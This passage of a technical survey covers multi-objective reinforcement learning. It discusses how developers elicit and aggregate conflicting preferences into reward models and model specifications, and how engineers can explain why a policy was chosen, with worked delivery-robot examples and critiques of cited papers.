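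Newer methods mostly differ in how they choose questions. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans several questions ahead by treating the interview as a Markov decision process whose reward is the reduction in uncertainty. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) helps users balance privacy against accuracy. It looks for the pair of options whose comparison should most improve the final result. These aims can conflict. Once the manager has picked B, asking her about A and D reduces uncertainty about her weight but can't lead to a better choice among the five policies.

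If a user's preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, learning them need not take an impractical number of questions. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms that find a nearly optimal policy for one user when the task is fully known. The number of comparisons they need grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

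### When someone can't decide

A manager who compares A with D might say she can't choose. If her utility is a weighted sum, this suggests that her weight is close to 0.5. But she may have no exchange rate between deliveries and safety, in which case her answer reveals no weight. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives both cases the same label, 0.5. It also collects comparisons under stated weights, which makes indecision less likely but requires someone to supply the weights.

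In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two options give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. In their model, "incomparable" is more likely when the differences between the options vary more across objectives. With one choice of settings, a person comparing A with D would answer "incomparable" about 97% of the time, while a person comparing B with E would prefer B 56% of the time and answer "incomparable" 31% of the time.

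The extra answer helps the algorithm learn a separate reward for each objective, but it makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model with a few natural properties gives a convex training problem. An algorithm can therefore end up with rewards that fit the answers less well than others would. Their method also requires engineers to know in advance how many objectives there are.

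### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons from many people and train a single reward model on all of them. Suppose 60% of the robot's raters give deliveries a weight of 0.8 and prefer A, while 40% give deliveries a weight of 0.2 and prefer D. The average weight is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, at which B is the best policy. B has the highest average utility, although it is no rater's first choice.

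Training on comparisons doesn't necessarily find B. The usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each option $a$ a reward $r(a)$ and assumes that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r(b)-r(a)})$. Let $p(a,b)$ be the actual share of raters who prefer $a$. If training shows every pair equally often, then, leaving out a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite, the best fit satisfies

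$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{r(b)-r(a)}} = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b) \quad \text{for every } a$$

The model therefore matches each option's overall win rate, and an option with a higher win rate gets a higher reward. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

| Policy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Win rate among A to D | Win rate among A to E |
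|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6.48 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 7.6 | 6.4 | 7.12 | 53% | 65% |
| C | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.10 | 47% | 60% |
| D | 4.2 | 7.8 | 5.64 | 40% | 40% |
| E | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.88 | – | 25% |

If raters compare only A to D, the reward model ranks A first, even though A gives the minority less than half the utility that D does. If the developers add E to the comparisons, B ranks first, even though nobody wants E and another policy dominates it. This happens because everyone prefers B to E, while only 60% prefer A to E. The learned reward thus depends on which options the developers show the raters.

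Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result for "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity and the objective the rater was judging. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The reward model therefore learns to favor answers that leave the grants out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

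No better algorithm can fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which option has the highest average utility, even with unlimited data, because they don't show how strongly people feel. The robot's minority would give the same answers if D were worth a hundred times as much to them. The Borda count agrees with average utility if hidden context acts as well-behaved random noise that affects every option alike, but that poorly describes two groups with opposite priorities.

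Raters can also gain by lying. When the comparisons include E, the majority could claim to prefer E to B and C. B's win rate would then fall to 50%, E's would rise to 55%, and A would win with 60%.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training:

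| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The researchers tested the reward models but not chatbots trained with them, so the effect on actual answers is uncertain. If a model had learned the two utilities in the robot example correctly, B would score highest under the same cautious rule, with a lower utility of 6.4.

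### Combining policies instead of rewards

Average utility has its own problem, because people's utilities have no common unit. Multiplying the minority's utilities by four would give D the highest average instead of B, without changing how either group behaves. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid this by using only each person's ranking of the policies.

An ordinary task has infinitely many policies, so a policy can't be ranked by counting how many fall below it. Instead, each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Across all policies, these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a person's average reward from a policy is a weighted sum of its frequencies. The policy's rank is the share of the solid's volume that the person likes less than that policy.

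With this measure, they prove that some policy is at least as good for every person as a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of all policies, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the solid's centre of gravity, because any flat cut through it leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each person, one such cut separates the policies that are better than the centre from those that are worse. The centre does not depend on people's preferences, so it may be a poor choice. An algorithm therefore searches for a policy with the highest guarantee.

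Suppose the robot can follow only A or D and chooses at random each morning. The best guarantee comes from following each policy half the time, which both groups like at least as much as half of all possible mixtures. Group size doesn't matter here, so the answer would be the same if 99% of people preferred A. Another rule in the paper, the proportional veto core, accounts for group size by letting any 40% of people veto about 40% of the policies. Under that rule, the robot would follow A on 60% of mornings and D on 40%.

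Measuring volume makes the result depend on how engineers describe the task. Suppose they list two versions of A that differ only in the colour of the robot's lights. Mixtures that mostly use A then make up more of the volume, and the policy with the best guarantee uses A on about 71% of mornings instead of 50%. Adding E to the pooled comparisons has a similar effect.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximising the total reward nearly ignored one person, while the rule with the best guarantee gave everyone similar results. On the Gini index, where zero means perfect equality, the two scored 0.44 and 0.02. But the researchers gave people rewards on very different scales, which puts a plain total at a disadvantage. Maximising the total after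 rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 would have been a stronger baseline.

The method requires a complete model of the environment, and Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states and actions. The warehouse task had 243 states. A language model has a different state for every possible text, so for now the approach is more useful as a standard for judging compromises than as a way to train chatbots. Some of the voting rules are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that is the first choice of the most people is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

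### When written rules leave the trade-off open

AI companies also state the trade-offs they want in documents called model specifications or constitutions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one example, the user has to address a company's board in half an hour and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

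Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered about 300,000 requests. For each request, another model wrote a seven-point scale, from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it, and placed every answer on it. More than 220,000 requests produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

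Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three judge models voted on each answer, and an answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

| Requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
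| Strong disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no answer that the specification clearly allows. In some cases, its rules contradicted each other. When a request was risky but might have been for legitimate research, helping broke the safety rules and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases, the specification used vague terms. Two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions took opposite sides, and both failed the requirement to be objective, though it isn't clear what a neutral answer would be.

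A specification, like a minimum on each objective, can also be too permissive to distinguish better answers from worse ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternative, but all the answers met the specification.

A model can also fail by breaking a clear rule, so not every failure is evidence of a gap in the document. The judges were language models too, and any two of them agreed on only about 68% to 77% of answers. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules. In one, the judges disagreed about whether a home-school science plan that leaves out evolution at the parents' request is factually accurate.

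When the rules don't settle how to respond, models from different developers express different values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. So people who choose a chatbot also choose a trade-off, probably without knowing it.

### Who should set the trade-off

Letting users choose avoids the need for a compromise. If each of the robot's two groups gets its favourite policy, average utility is 8.16, compared with 7.12 if everyone gets B. A minority can get the policy it prefers without outvoting the majority, and developers don't have to compare one person's utility with another's.

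The main argument for fixing the trade-off centrally is that other people bear some of the consequences. A customer who sets the robot to A gets more deliveries, but pedestrians face the extra risk. The user with the cloud proposal would be happy with a confident paragraph, but it would mislead the board members. Users may also not know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of Pell Grants can't turn up the weight on financial aid, so the default setting matters most to the people least able to change it. A single fixed trade-off is also easier to test.

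Under central control, somebody has to decide whose values count. Zhang and colleagues cite a project that asked 1,002 members of the public to help write a model's principles and found that different groups prioritised conflicting values. Asking the public makes the decision more legitimate, but it brings back the problem of combining preferences.

A compromise is to set minimums centrally and let users choose among the policies that meet them. This seems the most defensible arrangement when the risks to others can be measured, but the benefit depends heavily on the minimum. If every robot needs a safety score of at least 5, the majority gets B, the minority gets D, and average utility is 7.68, which keeps about half the gain from free choice. If the minimum is 7, the majority gets C and the average falls to 6.42, lower than if everyone had B. These averages include only the robots' users,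 not the pedestrians the minimum is meant to protect.

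## Explaining a choice when other policies would also have done

Someone may later ask why the trade-off was chosen, whoever set it. Suppose the delivery robot follows B, and a customer whose parcel is late asks why it doesn't follow A. The engineers can't reply that B is the only good policy, because A is on the Pareto front too.

### Three answers to "why B and not A?"

The engineers could explain choosing B by comparing results: B makes two fewer deliveries per shift than A but scores four points higher on safety. They could state a value judgement, that they gave the two objectives equal weight, which makes four points of safety worth more than two deliveries. Or they could describe the training, saying that they ran an algorithm that ended with B and stopped after B passed their tests.

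The comparison of results is a fact about the options, and it is just as true for someone who prefers A. The value judgement turns that fact into a reason for choosing B, and the customer can dispute that judgement. The training history is partly an accident, because a different random seed might have produced another policy with much the same score, and the engineers would then be defending that policy instead.

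Any of these answers can mislead a customer who hears only that one. Giving up two deliveries to gain four points of safety sounds like a good trade, but not to someone who values each delivery at more than two points. "We gave them equal weight" wrongly suggests that only equal weights lead to B, when a wide range of weights does. "That's how the training turned out" omits that the engineers could have trained again.

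People can also give a reason that had no influence on the choice. Suppose the engineers accept any policy that scores at least 6 with equal weights, and they test A first. A scores 6, so they stop without testing B. If someone asks why the robot doesn't follow B, the engineers might reply that two deliveries are worth four points of safety. But they chose A because it was the first acceptable policy they tested, and their reply is false by their own weights, which give B a score of 7.

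Stating every reason as an exchange rate causes a different problem. The manager who wants a safety score of at least 7 chooses C. A program that explains her choice by exchange rates would report that B's three extra deliveries aren't worth 1.5 points of safety, and that D's extra 1.5 points of safety aren't worth two deliveries. Each statement sounds reasonable alone, but no exchange rate fits both, because C is an unsupported policy. A reader who notices the contradiction can tell that her rule isn't a weighted sum.

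### Splitting a preference into separate rewards

Many single rewards are really sums of meaningful parts. The reward for agents that play the video game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), let the agent observe the parts separately. For each part $c$, the agent learns a value $Q_c(s,a)$, the total of that reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It still chooses the action with the highest sum. To explain why it prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, a program subtracts one set of values from the other:

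$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A bar chart of these differences has one bar per reward. Positive bars show reasons for the agent's choice, and negative bars show reasons against it.

Ten or more bars may be too many to read, so the researchers define a minimal sufficient explanation. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative bars. The explanation keeps the smallest set of positive bars that outweighs them:

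$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M}\ |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c > d$$

The program then adds the smallest set of negative bars that makes all of those positive bars necessary. To find this set, it drops the smallest bar from $\mathrm{MSX}^{+}$ and searches for the fewest negative bars that together outweigh the bars left in $\mathrm{MSX}^{+}$.

Suppose the robot's safety reward has three parts, and B's advantage over A is 2.5 points for pedestrians, 1 for cyclists and 0.5 for parked cars. If each delivery is worth one point of safety, the pedestrian bar alone outweighs the two lost deliveries, so the explanation needs only the pedestrian and delivery bars, two of the four. If the same four points were divided as 1.5, 1.5 and 1, it would need three bars. The robot's behaviour and total reward are the same in both cases, so the length of the explanation depends on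 how the designers divided the reward.

The bars can also mix facts with values, because each one has to include its objective's weight for them to add up to the agent's total. At equal weights, the bars for B against A are −1 for deliveries and +2 for safety. At a weight of 0.6 on deliveries, they are −1.2 and +1.6. Someone who sees only the bars can't tell whether the robot's results changed or its designers' priorities did. Showing the unweighted differences next to the weights would avoid this.

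A decomposition is also misleading if its parts are based on incompatible assumptions about what the agent will do next. An earlier learning method, HRA, updates each part as if the agent will pursue only that reward from then on. The robot described earlier spends its morning on empty roads and its afternoon near a school. Driving like A earns (7, 1) in the morning. In the afternoon, A earns (3, 1) and D earns (1, 5). HRA would estimate deliveries as if the robot followed A in the afternoon, and safety as if it followed D, giving a combined prediction of (10, 6). No policy achieves this. Following A all day gives (10, 2), and switching to D at noon gives (8, 6).

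Juozapaitis and colleagues' remedy is to pick the next action by the total and then update every part for that same action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\big], \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The parts provably converge to the right values when the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

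The researchers compared the methods on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The agent that used HRA reached the cell directly below a treasure and then walked into the wall until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, whereas the gold part of the agent's decomposed values predicted that it could still collect gold after bumping into the wall. The treasure part predicted that it could still take the treasure too, so bumping into the wall looked best. The decomposed values accurately described the agent's calculation, which helped the researchers find the fault, but the predictions were wrong because the agent collected neither gold nor treasure.

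These tests were demonstrations for specialists. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested the bars with a wider audience, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. The bars helped people understand what the agent was doing. In two later experiments, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) compared reward bars, displays of what another action would have led to, and a combination of the two. Participants had to predict which of two rewards an agent gave more weight to. Someone could do this correctly and still not know whether the agent's priorities match their own.

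### Contrasting a plan with its alternatives

To judge whether B is right for her, a customer needs to see what else the robot could have done. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for finding and describing suitable alternatives. Its example is also a delivery robot, which has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on people in private areas. The robot's planner minimises a weighted sum of expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness.

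For each objective $i$ that could be better, the method looks for a plan that improves it by at least a set amount and is otherwise as good as possible. With $J_i^{\pi}$ for the expected cost of plan $\pi$ on objective $i$, $D_i$ for the cost of the chosen plan, and $\delta_i$ for the required improvement, it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{j\ne i}k_j J_j^{\pi} + k_i' J_i^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i^{\pi} \le D_i - \delta_i$$

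The $k_j$ are the planner's original weights. The weight $k_i'$ is small because the constraint already accounts for that objective. The search allows only plans without randomness, which are easier to describe and better suited to a one-time trip.

A template then turns each alternative into a few sentences stating what it would improve and by how much, what it would worsen, and that the gain isn't worth the loss. For example, an alternative route might be five minutes faster but add 0.4 expected collisions. The explanation reports collisions and minutes as numbers. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive. If no plan could improve an objective, the explanation states that the objective's value is already the best possible.

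The size of the required gain affects which alternatives the user sees. If the robot follows B, the alternative with more deliveries is A. The alternative with more safety is C if the required gain is 1.5 points or less, and D if it is between 1.5 and 3. Suppose a user thinks a delivery is worth 0.55 points of safety. She would prefer B to both A and C, so an explanation with a small required gain would convince her that B is best. But she would be better off with D, which adds three points of safety and gives up five deliveries, worth 2.75 points to her. With a larger required gain she would see D, but the manager who needs a safety score of 7 would not see C. Sukkerd and colleagues recommend a gain large enough to make the contrast clear, and suggest that users could choose it themselves in an interactive version.

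The researchers tested the explanations on 106 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded seven who gave invalid answers, which left 49 in the control group and 50 in the group that received explanations. Each participant got a price list that represented someone's preferences, such as a dollar for every second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available by those prices in three different buildings. The plan was the best in half of the 48 test questions, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities. Both groups saw the plan on a map with its time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanations added one to three alternatives.

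The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The discussion in the paper describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which mixes up odds and probabilities. Converting the fitted odds into probabilities, for a typical participant and question, gives a clearer picture:

| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
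|---|---|---|
| Matched the given preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Did not match them | 44% | 75% |

Explanations helped most when the robot had the wrong priorities, which is when people most need to notice the mismatch. Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. It was no lower for plans that didn't match the preferences, even though participants did worse on them.

The study is good evidence that seeing alternatives helps, but weaker evidence that the explanatory sentences do, because the control group didn't see the alternatives. Participants had prices and a calculator, so a bare table of alternatives might have worked just as well. They also had ready-made preferences, which most customers don't.

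The template suits an exact planner, because its plan is guaranteed to be the best under its weights. A training algorithm may not find the best policy, so the sentence saying that the gain is not worth the loss may be false. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) nevertheless applies a similar template to a learned policy for a simulated robot. One of its example sentences gives the expected alive bonus as 150. An alive bonus is a reward that designers add to keep a simulated robot from falling over, and few users would know what a value of 150 means.

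Even a clear comparison of results doesn't explain why more safety has to mean fewer deliveries, which is the kind of thing people often want to know. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), asked 20 people to explain why a plan became slower, or impossible, after someone added a constraint. In one task, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and the trip takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck. A descriptive explanation would be that the truck takes a longer route, while a causal one would be that the meat would spoil unless the driver went to the butcher first. Of the 160 explanations, 123 were causal.

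Krarup and colleagues also checked the causes that people named by removing each one from the task, for example by letting the meat stay fresh, and solving the task again. Of 265 causes, 159 accounted for the whole difference between the plans and 48 for none of it. In a satellite task, some participants blamed the time needed to switch on a second camera, although the satellite could do that while doing something else.

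An engineer could apply the same check to the delivery robot. If B is slower than A because it waits at a school crossing, removing the crossing from the simulation should close the gap of two deliveries. The evidence for this is indirect, because the tasks in the study judged plans on only one objective, time. The 160 explanations also came from only 20 people, so the paper's significance tests, which treat them as independent, overstate how certain the result is.

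### Identical behaviour, different explanations

Another popular way to explain a neural network is to rank its inputs by importance. For a network that controls a taxi, fuel might rank first and the passenger's destination last. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* tests whether policies that behave identically have the same ranking.

The researchers computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy it from the same examples, varying only the random seed. To check whether any two copies behave identically, they used a model checker, a program that works through every possibility. Passengers appear at random places, so just watching the copies drive might miss a rare difference. The model checker starts from the first state, gets the network's action, adds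 every possible next state with its probability, and repeats this for each new state. This produces a complete map of what can happen under that policy. If two policies have the same map, no amount of observation in that environment could distinguish them.

The 100 networks fell into ten groups with different maps. The largest group contained 82 networks, all of which complete the five jobs with certainty.

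The researchers then ranked each of these 82 networks' ten inputs by how strongly a small change in the input would affect the network's output, and the rankings differed. The published table covers 21 networks that share their ranking with at least one other, and even these have nine different rankings. Fuel is second in some, for example, and third in others, behind one of the taxi's coordinates. But the differences are smaller than the paper's summary might suggest, because all 21 networks have the same five inputs at the top, with the same one first and the same one fifth.

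The top-ranked input is a flag called "done". If it changes only when a run ends, as its name suggests, it can't explain any decision the taxi makes during the run. The ranking measures how sensitive a network is to each input, and a network can be very sensitive to an input that never changes while the taxi is driving.

Such a ranking therefore describes the particular network more than the behaviour. If an engineer says that the taxi turned back because of its fuel level, the ranking for an identical taxi with another network might support a different explanation. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* concludes that explanations are underdetermined in such cases, and that it is unclear which one to trust. For this taxi, the training history is probably the better explanation. All the networks turn back where they do because they copied the same optimal policy,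 which turned back there to complete its jobs.

The internal differences mattered when the task changed. The researchers required five of the identical policies to complete more jobs than the networks had trained for. With six jobs, the chance of success ranged from 50% to 100%. With seven, two of the policies always failed, one always succeeded, and the others succeeded 18% and 94% of the time. The maps for five jobs had left out states that the taxi could reach only on a longer shift, and the networks acted differently in those states.

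This gives people a reason to look inside networks that behave alike, but the study doesn't establish that feature rankings are the right tool, because it didn't test whether a network's ranking predicts how well it will perform when given extra jobs. If networks with similar rankings failed in similar ways, the rankings would help predict failures even though they can't explain ordinary behaviour.

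### Removing a behaviour to see what it contributed

Engineers can also explain a policy by its recurring behaviors. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to measure how much each behavior contributes to each objective. They start with an expert, a preference-conditioned policy that controls a simulated robot, and record 25 runs for each of three choices of weights. They cut the runs into overlapping segments of 20 steps, use a neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers, and group similar segments into clusters. One cluster might contain long leaps and another short hops.

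They then train a smaller network to imitate the expert from all the segments, and further copies that each train without one of the clusters. If $R^i$ is the full imitator's return on objective $i$ and $R_c^i$ is the return of the copy trained without cluster $c$, the relative loss is

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i - R_c^i}{R^i}$$

For the half-cheetah, a running robot that has to balance speed against energy use, the results at equal weights were as follows:

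| Imitator's training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Change in speed | Change in energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 | – | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | +34% | −15% |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | +24% | −6% |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | −29% | +11% |

Rajapakse and colleagues looked at typical clips from each cluster. Cluster 0 contained small, slow hops, and the other two contained longer, faster strides. It makes sense that the robot speeds up without the slow hops, but in their discussion section the researchers reverse this result and say that cluster 0 drives speed.

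Removing cluster 0 also raised the sum of the two returns by about 7%. If the returns are in the units that the user's weights apply to, the slow hops made the result worse by the user's standard. It would then be wrong to explain the hops by saying that the weights favoured saving energy. They might be left over from training the expert or the imitator.

To summarise how far a cluster shifts the trade-off, the researchers define an attribution score. The printed formula contains an error, because it uses the loss on the first objective in both terms. At equal weights, it would always give zero. They presumably meant

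$$\mathrm{RAS}(c) = \big|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2\,\big|$$

The reported scores don't follow this consistently either. The half-cheetah's scores match the unweighted difference, which is 0.488 for cluster 0, the slow hops. The swimming robot's scores include the weights, and the highest is 0.363. The slow hops therefore seem to matter more, but with the weights included their score would be only 0.244. Readers are better off comparing the changes in each objective and ignoring the scores.

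Even a correct score would measure only shifts in the trade-off between objectives. The ant, a four-legged robot, earns separate rewards for moving along two axes. With the two rewards weighted equally, one of its clusters contained fast diagonal movement, which earns both. Removing that cluster cut both returns by 13% to 14%, more than removing any other, but the cluster got the lowest score (0.004) because the two losses nearly cancel out.

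A more serious limit is that Rajapakse and colleagues made all their measurements on imitators. At weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on saving energy, the swimmer's expert earned 51 for speed, while the imitator trained on all the data earned 70. That gap is about as large as the biggest effect of removing a cluster. One imitator trained on less data earned 50, so leaving out data brought the score closer to the expert's. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch but regard the imitators as close enough. They also report only one result for each imitator, so some of the apparent effects may come from random differences between training runs.

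Removing a cluster also tests whether a habit is necessary, not whether the expert relies on it. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, the half-cheetah's segments formed six clusters, and removing any one of them changed each return by less than 5%. The remaining clusters may have contained enough similar movement to replace it. The method also requires a lot of training. The half-cheetah alone took 15 training runs, three for the full imitators and 12 for the reduced ones.

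### Summarising a whole set of policies

Someone choosing from a large set of policies needs to know how the policies differ before asking about any one of them. Tools for other kinds of design often group options with similar results. Osika and colleagues argue that this is not enough for policies, because those with similar results can behave differently, so they group policies by both results and behaviour.

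They describe each policy's behaviour by the five most important states it visits in 50 runs. The importance of a state is the gap between the values of its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The gap is large where a mistake would have serious consequences, for example when another car is braking just ahead. Two policies are far apart in behaviour if the numbers describing their five states differ greatly. The calculation compares the states position by position, so two policies with the same five states in a different order can look different.

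A good grouping by results may be a poor grouping by behaviour. The silhouette index measures the quality of a grouping from −1 to 1 by comparing each policy's average distance to the others in its group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Grouping the robot's policies A with B and C with D gives an index of 0.43 for results. If A and C cut through the schoolyard while B and D keep to the main roads, grouping the policies by route would lower the index for results to −0.23. Osika and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm called PAN, which repeatedly splits, merges and recombines groups. It returns several groupings that balance results and behaviour differently, rather than combining the two qualities into one number.

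They compared PAN with k-medoids, a standard method that grouped the policies by results alone or by behaviour alone. The score is a hypervolume, but here it measures a set of groupings, not a set of policies:

| Environment | PAN | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Robot arm (Reacher) | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Mining cart (Minecart) | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

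The paper's description of the experiments lists a car on a mountain in place of the lunar lander, so it isn't clear which of the two produced the last row, the only one with a large difference. The comparison also favours PAN somewhat, because k-medoids doesn't optimise for a compromise between results and behaviour.

In the highway case, the agent earns rewards for driving fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. Training produced 12 undominated policies, all of which avoided collisions well, so the trade-off was between speed and lane. When the policies were grouped by results and then by behaviour, the two groupings agreed about as often as random ones would. Three fast policies had similar returns, but video clips showed two of them overtaking flexibly, while the third kept a long distance from the car in front and overtook very cautiously. A passenger would probably notice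 the difference at once. Osika and colleagues note that this kind of caution can be dangerous on a real road.

The method needs the agent's estimates of action values, which many algorithms don't produce. Mone and colleagues avoid this requirement by working from recordings. They train a network to turn each run into a list of numbers, so that similar runs get similar lists, and then average the lists from 50 runs of each policy. Their program flags pairs of policies that get similar results through very different behaviour. In the submarine example, it could flag policies that head in opposite directions, but it can't determine whether the difference matters.

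Summaries can also leave out the policy a user would want. Osika and colleagues suggest showing people without technical training only one representative policy from each group. If the robot's engineers group A with B and C with D, they might show A and D. A user who weights the objectives equally would score both at 6 and never see B, which scores 7.

### Are separate objectives easier to explain?

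Osika and colleagues call multi-objective reinforcement learning inherently more explainable than single-objective reinforcement learning because it makes the trade-offs visible. They also warn that comparing the policies takes users considerable effort. Both points can be right, because checking one policy is much easier than choosing among many.

To check a policy, a user needs at most one alternative per objective, so the Amsterdam traffic lights, with 11 objectives, would require at most 11 comparisons. Understanding how all 75 undominated settings relate to each other would mean comparing 2,775 pairs. The study by Sukkerd and colleagues supports the claim that explanations help users check a policy, at least with three objectives. There is much less evidence that they help users choose one. Osika and colleagues left user studies for later, and in the work on TREX the researchers inspected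 the clips themselves. The two traffic experts in Amsterdam chose a setting after about 20 questions, which shows that people can search a large set but doesn't show that they understand it.

Separate objectives are better than a single total when the rewards have names that people understand. A customer can learn something from a list of deliveries and near misses that they can't learn from a score of 7. But splitting up the rewards won't reveal that a route goes through a schoolyard if none of them measures that, or that the engineers stopped at the first policy that passed. To show when they stopped, the engineers would have to record how many policies they trained, which ones they tested and why they stopped, and include that record in the explanation.
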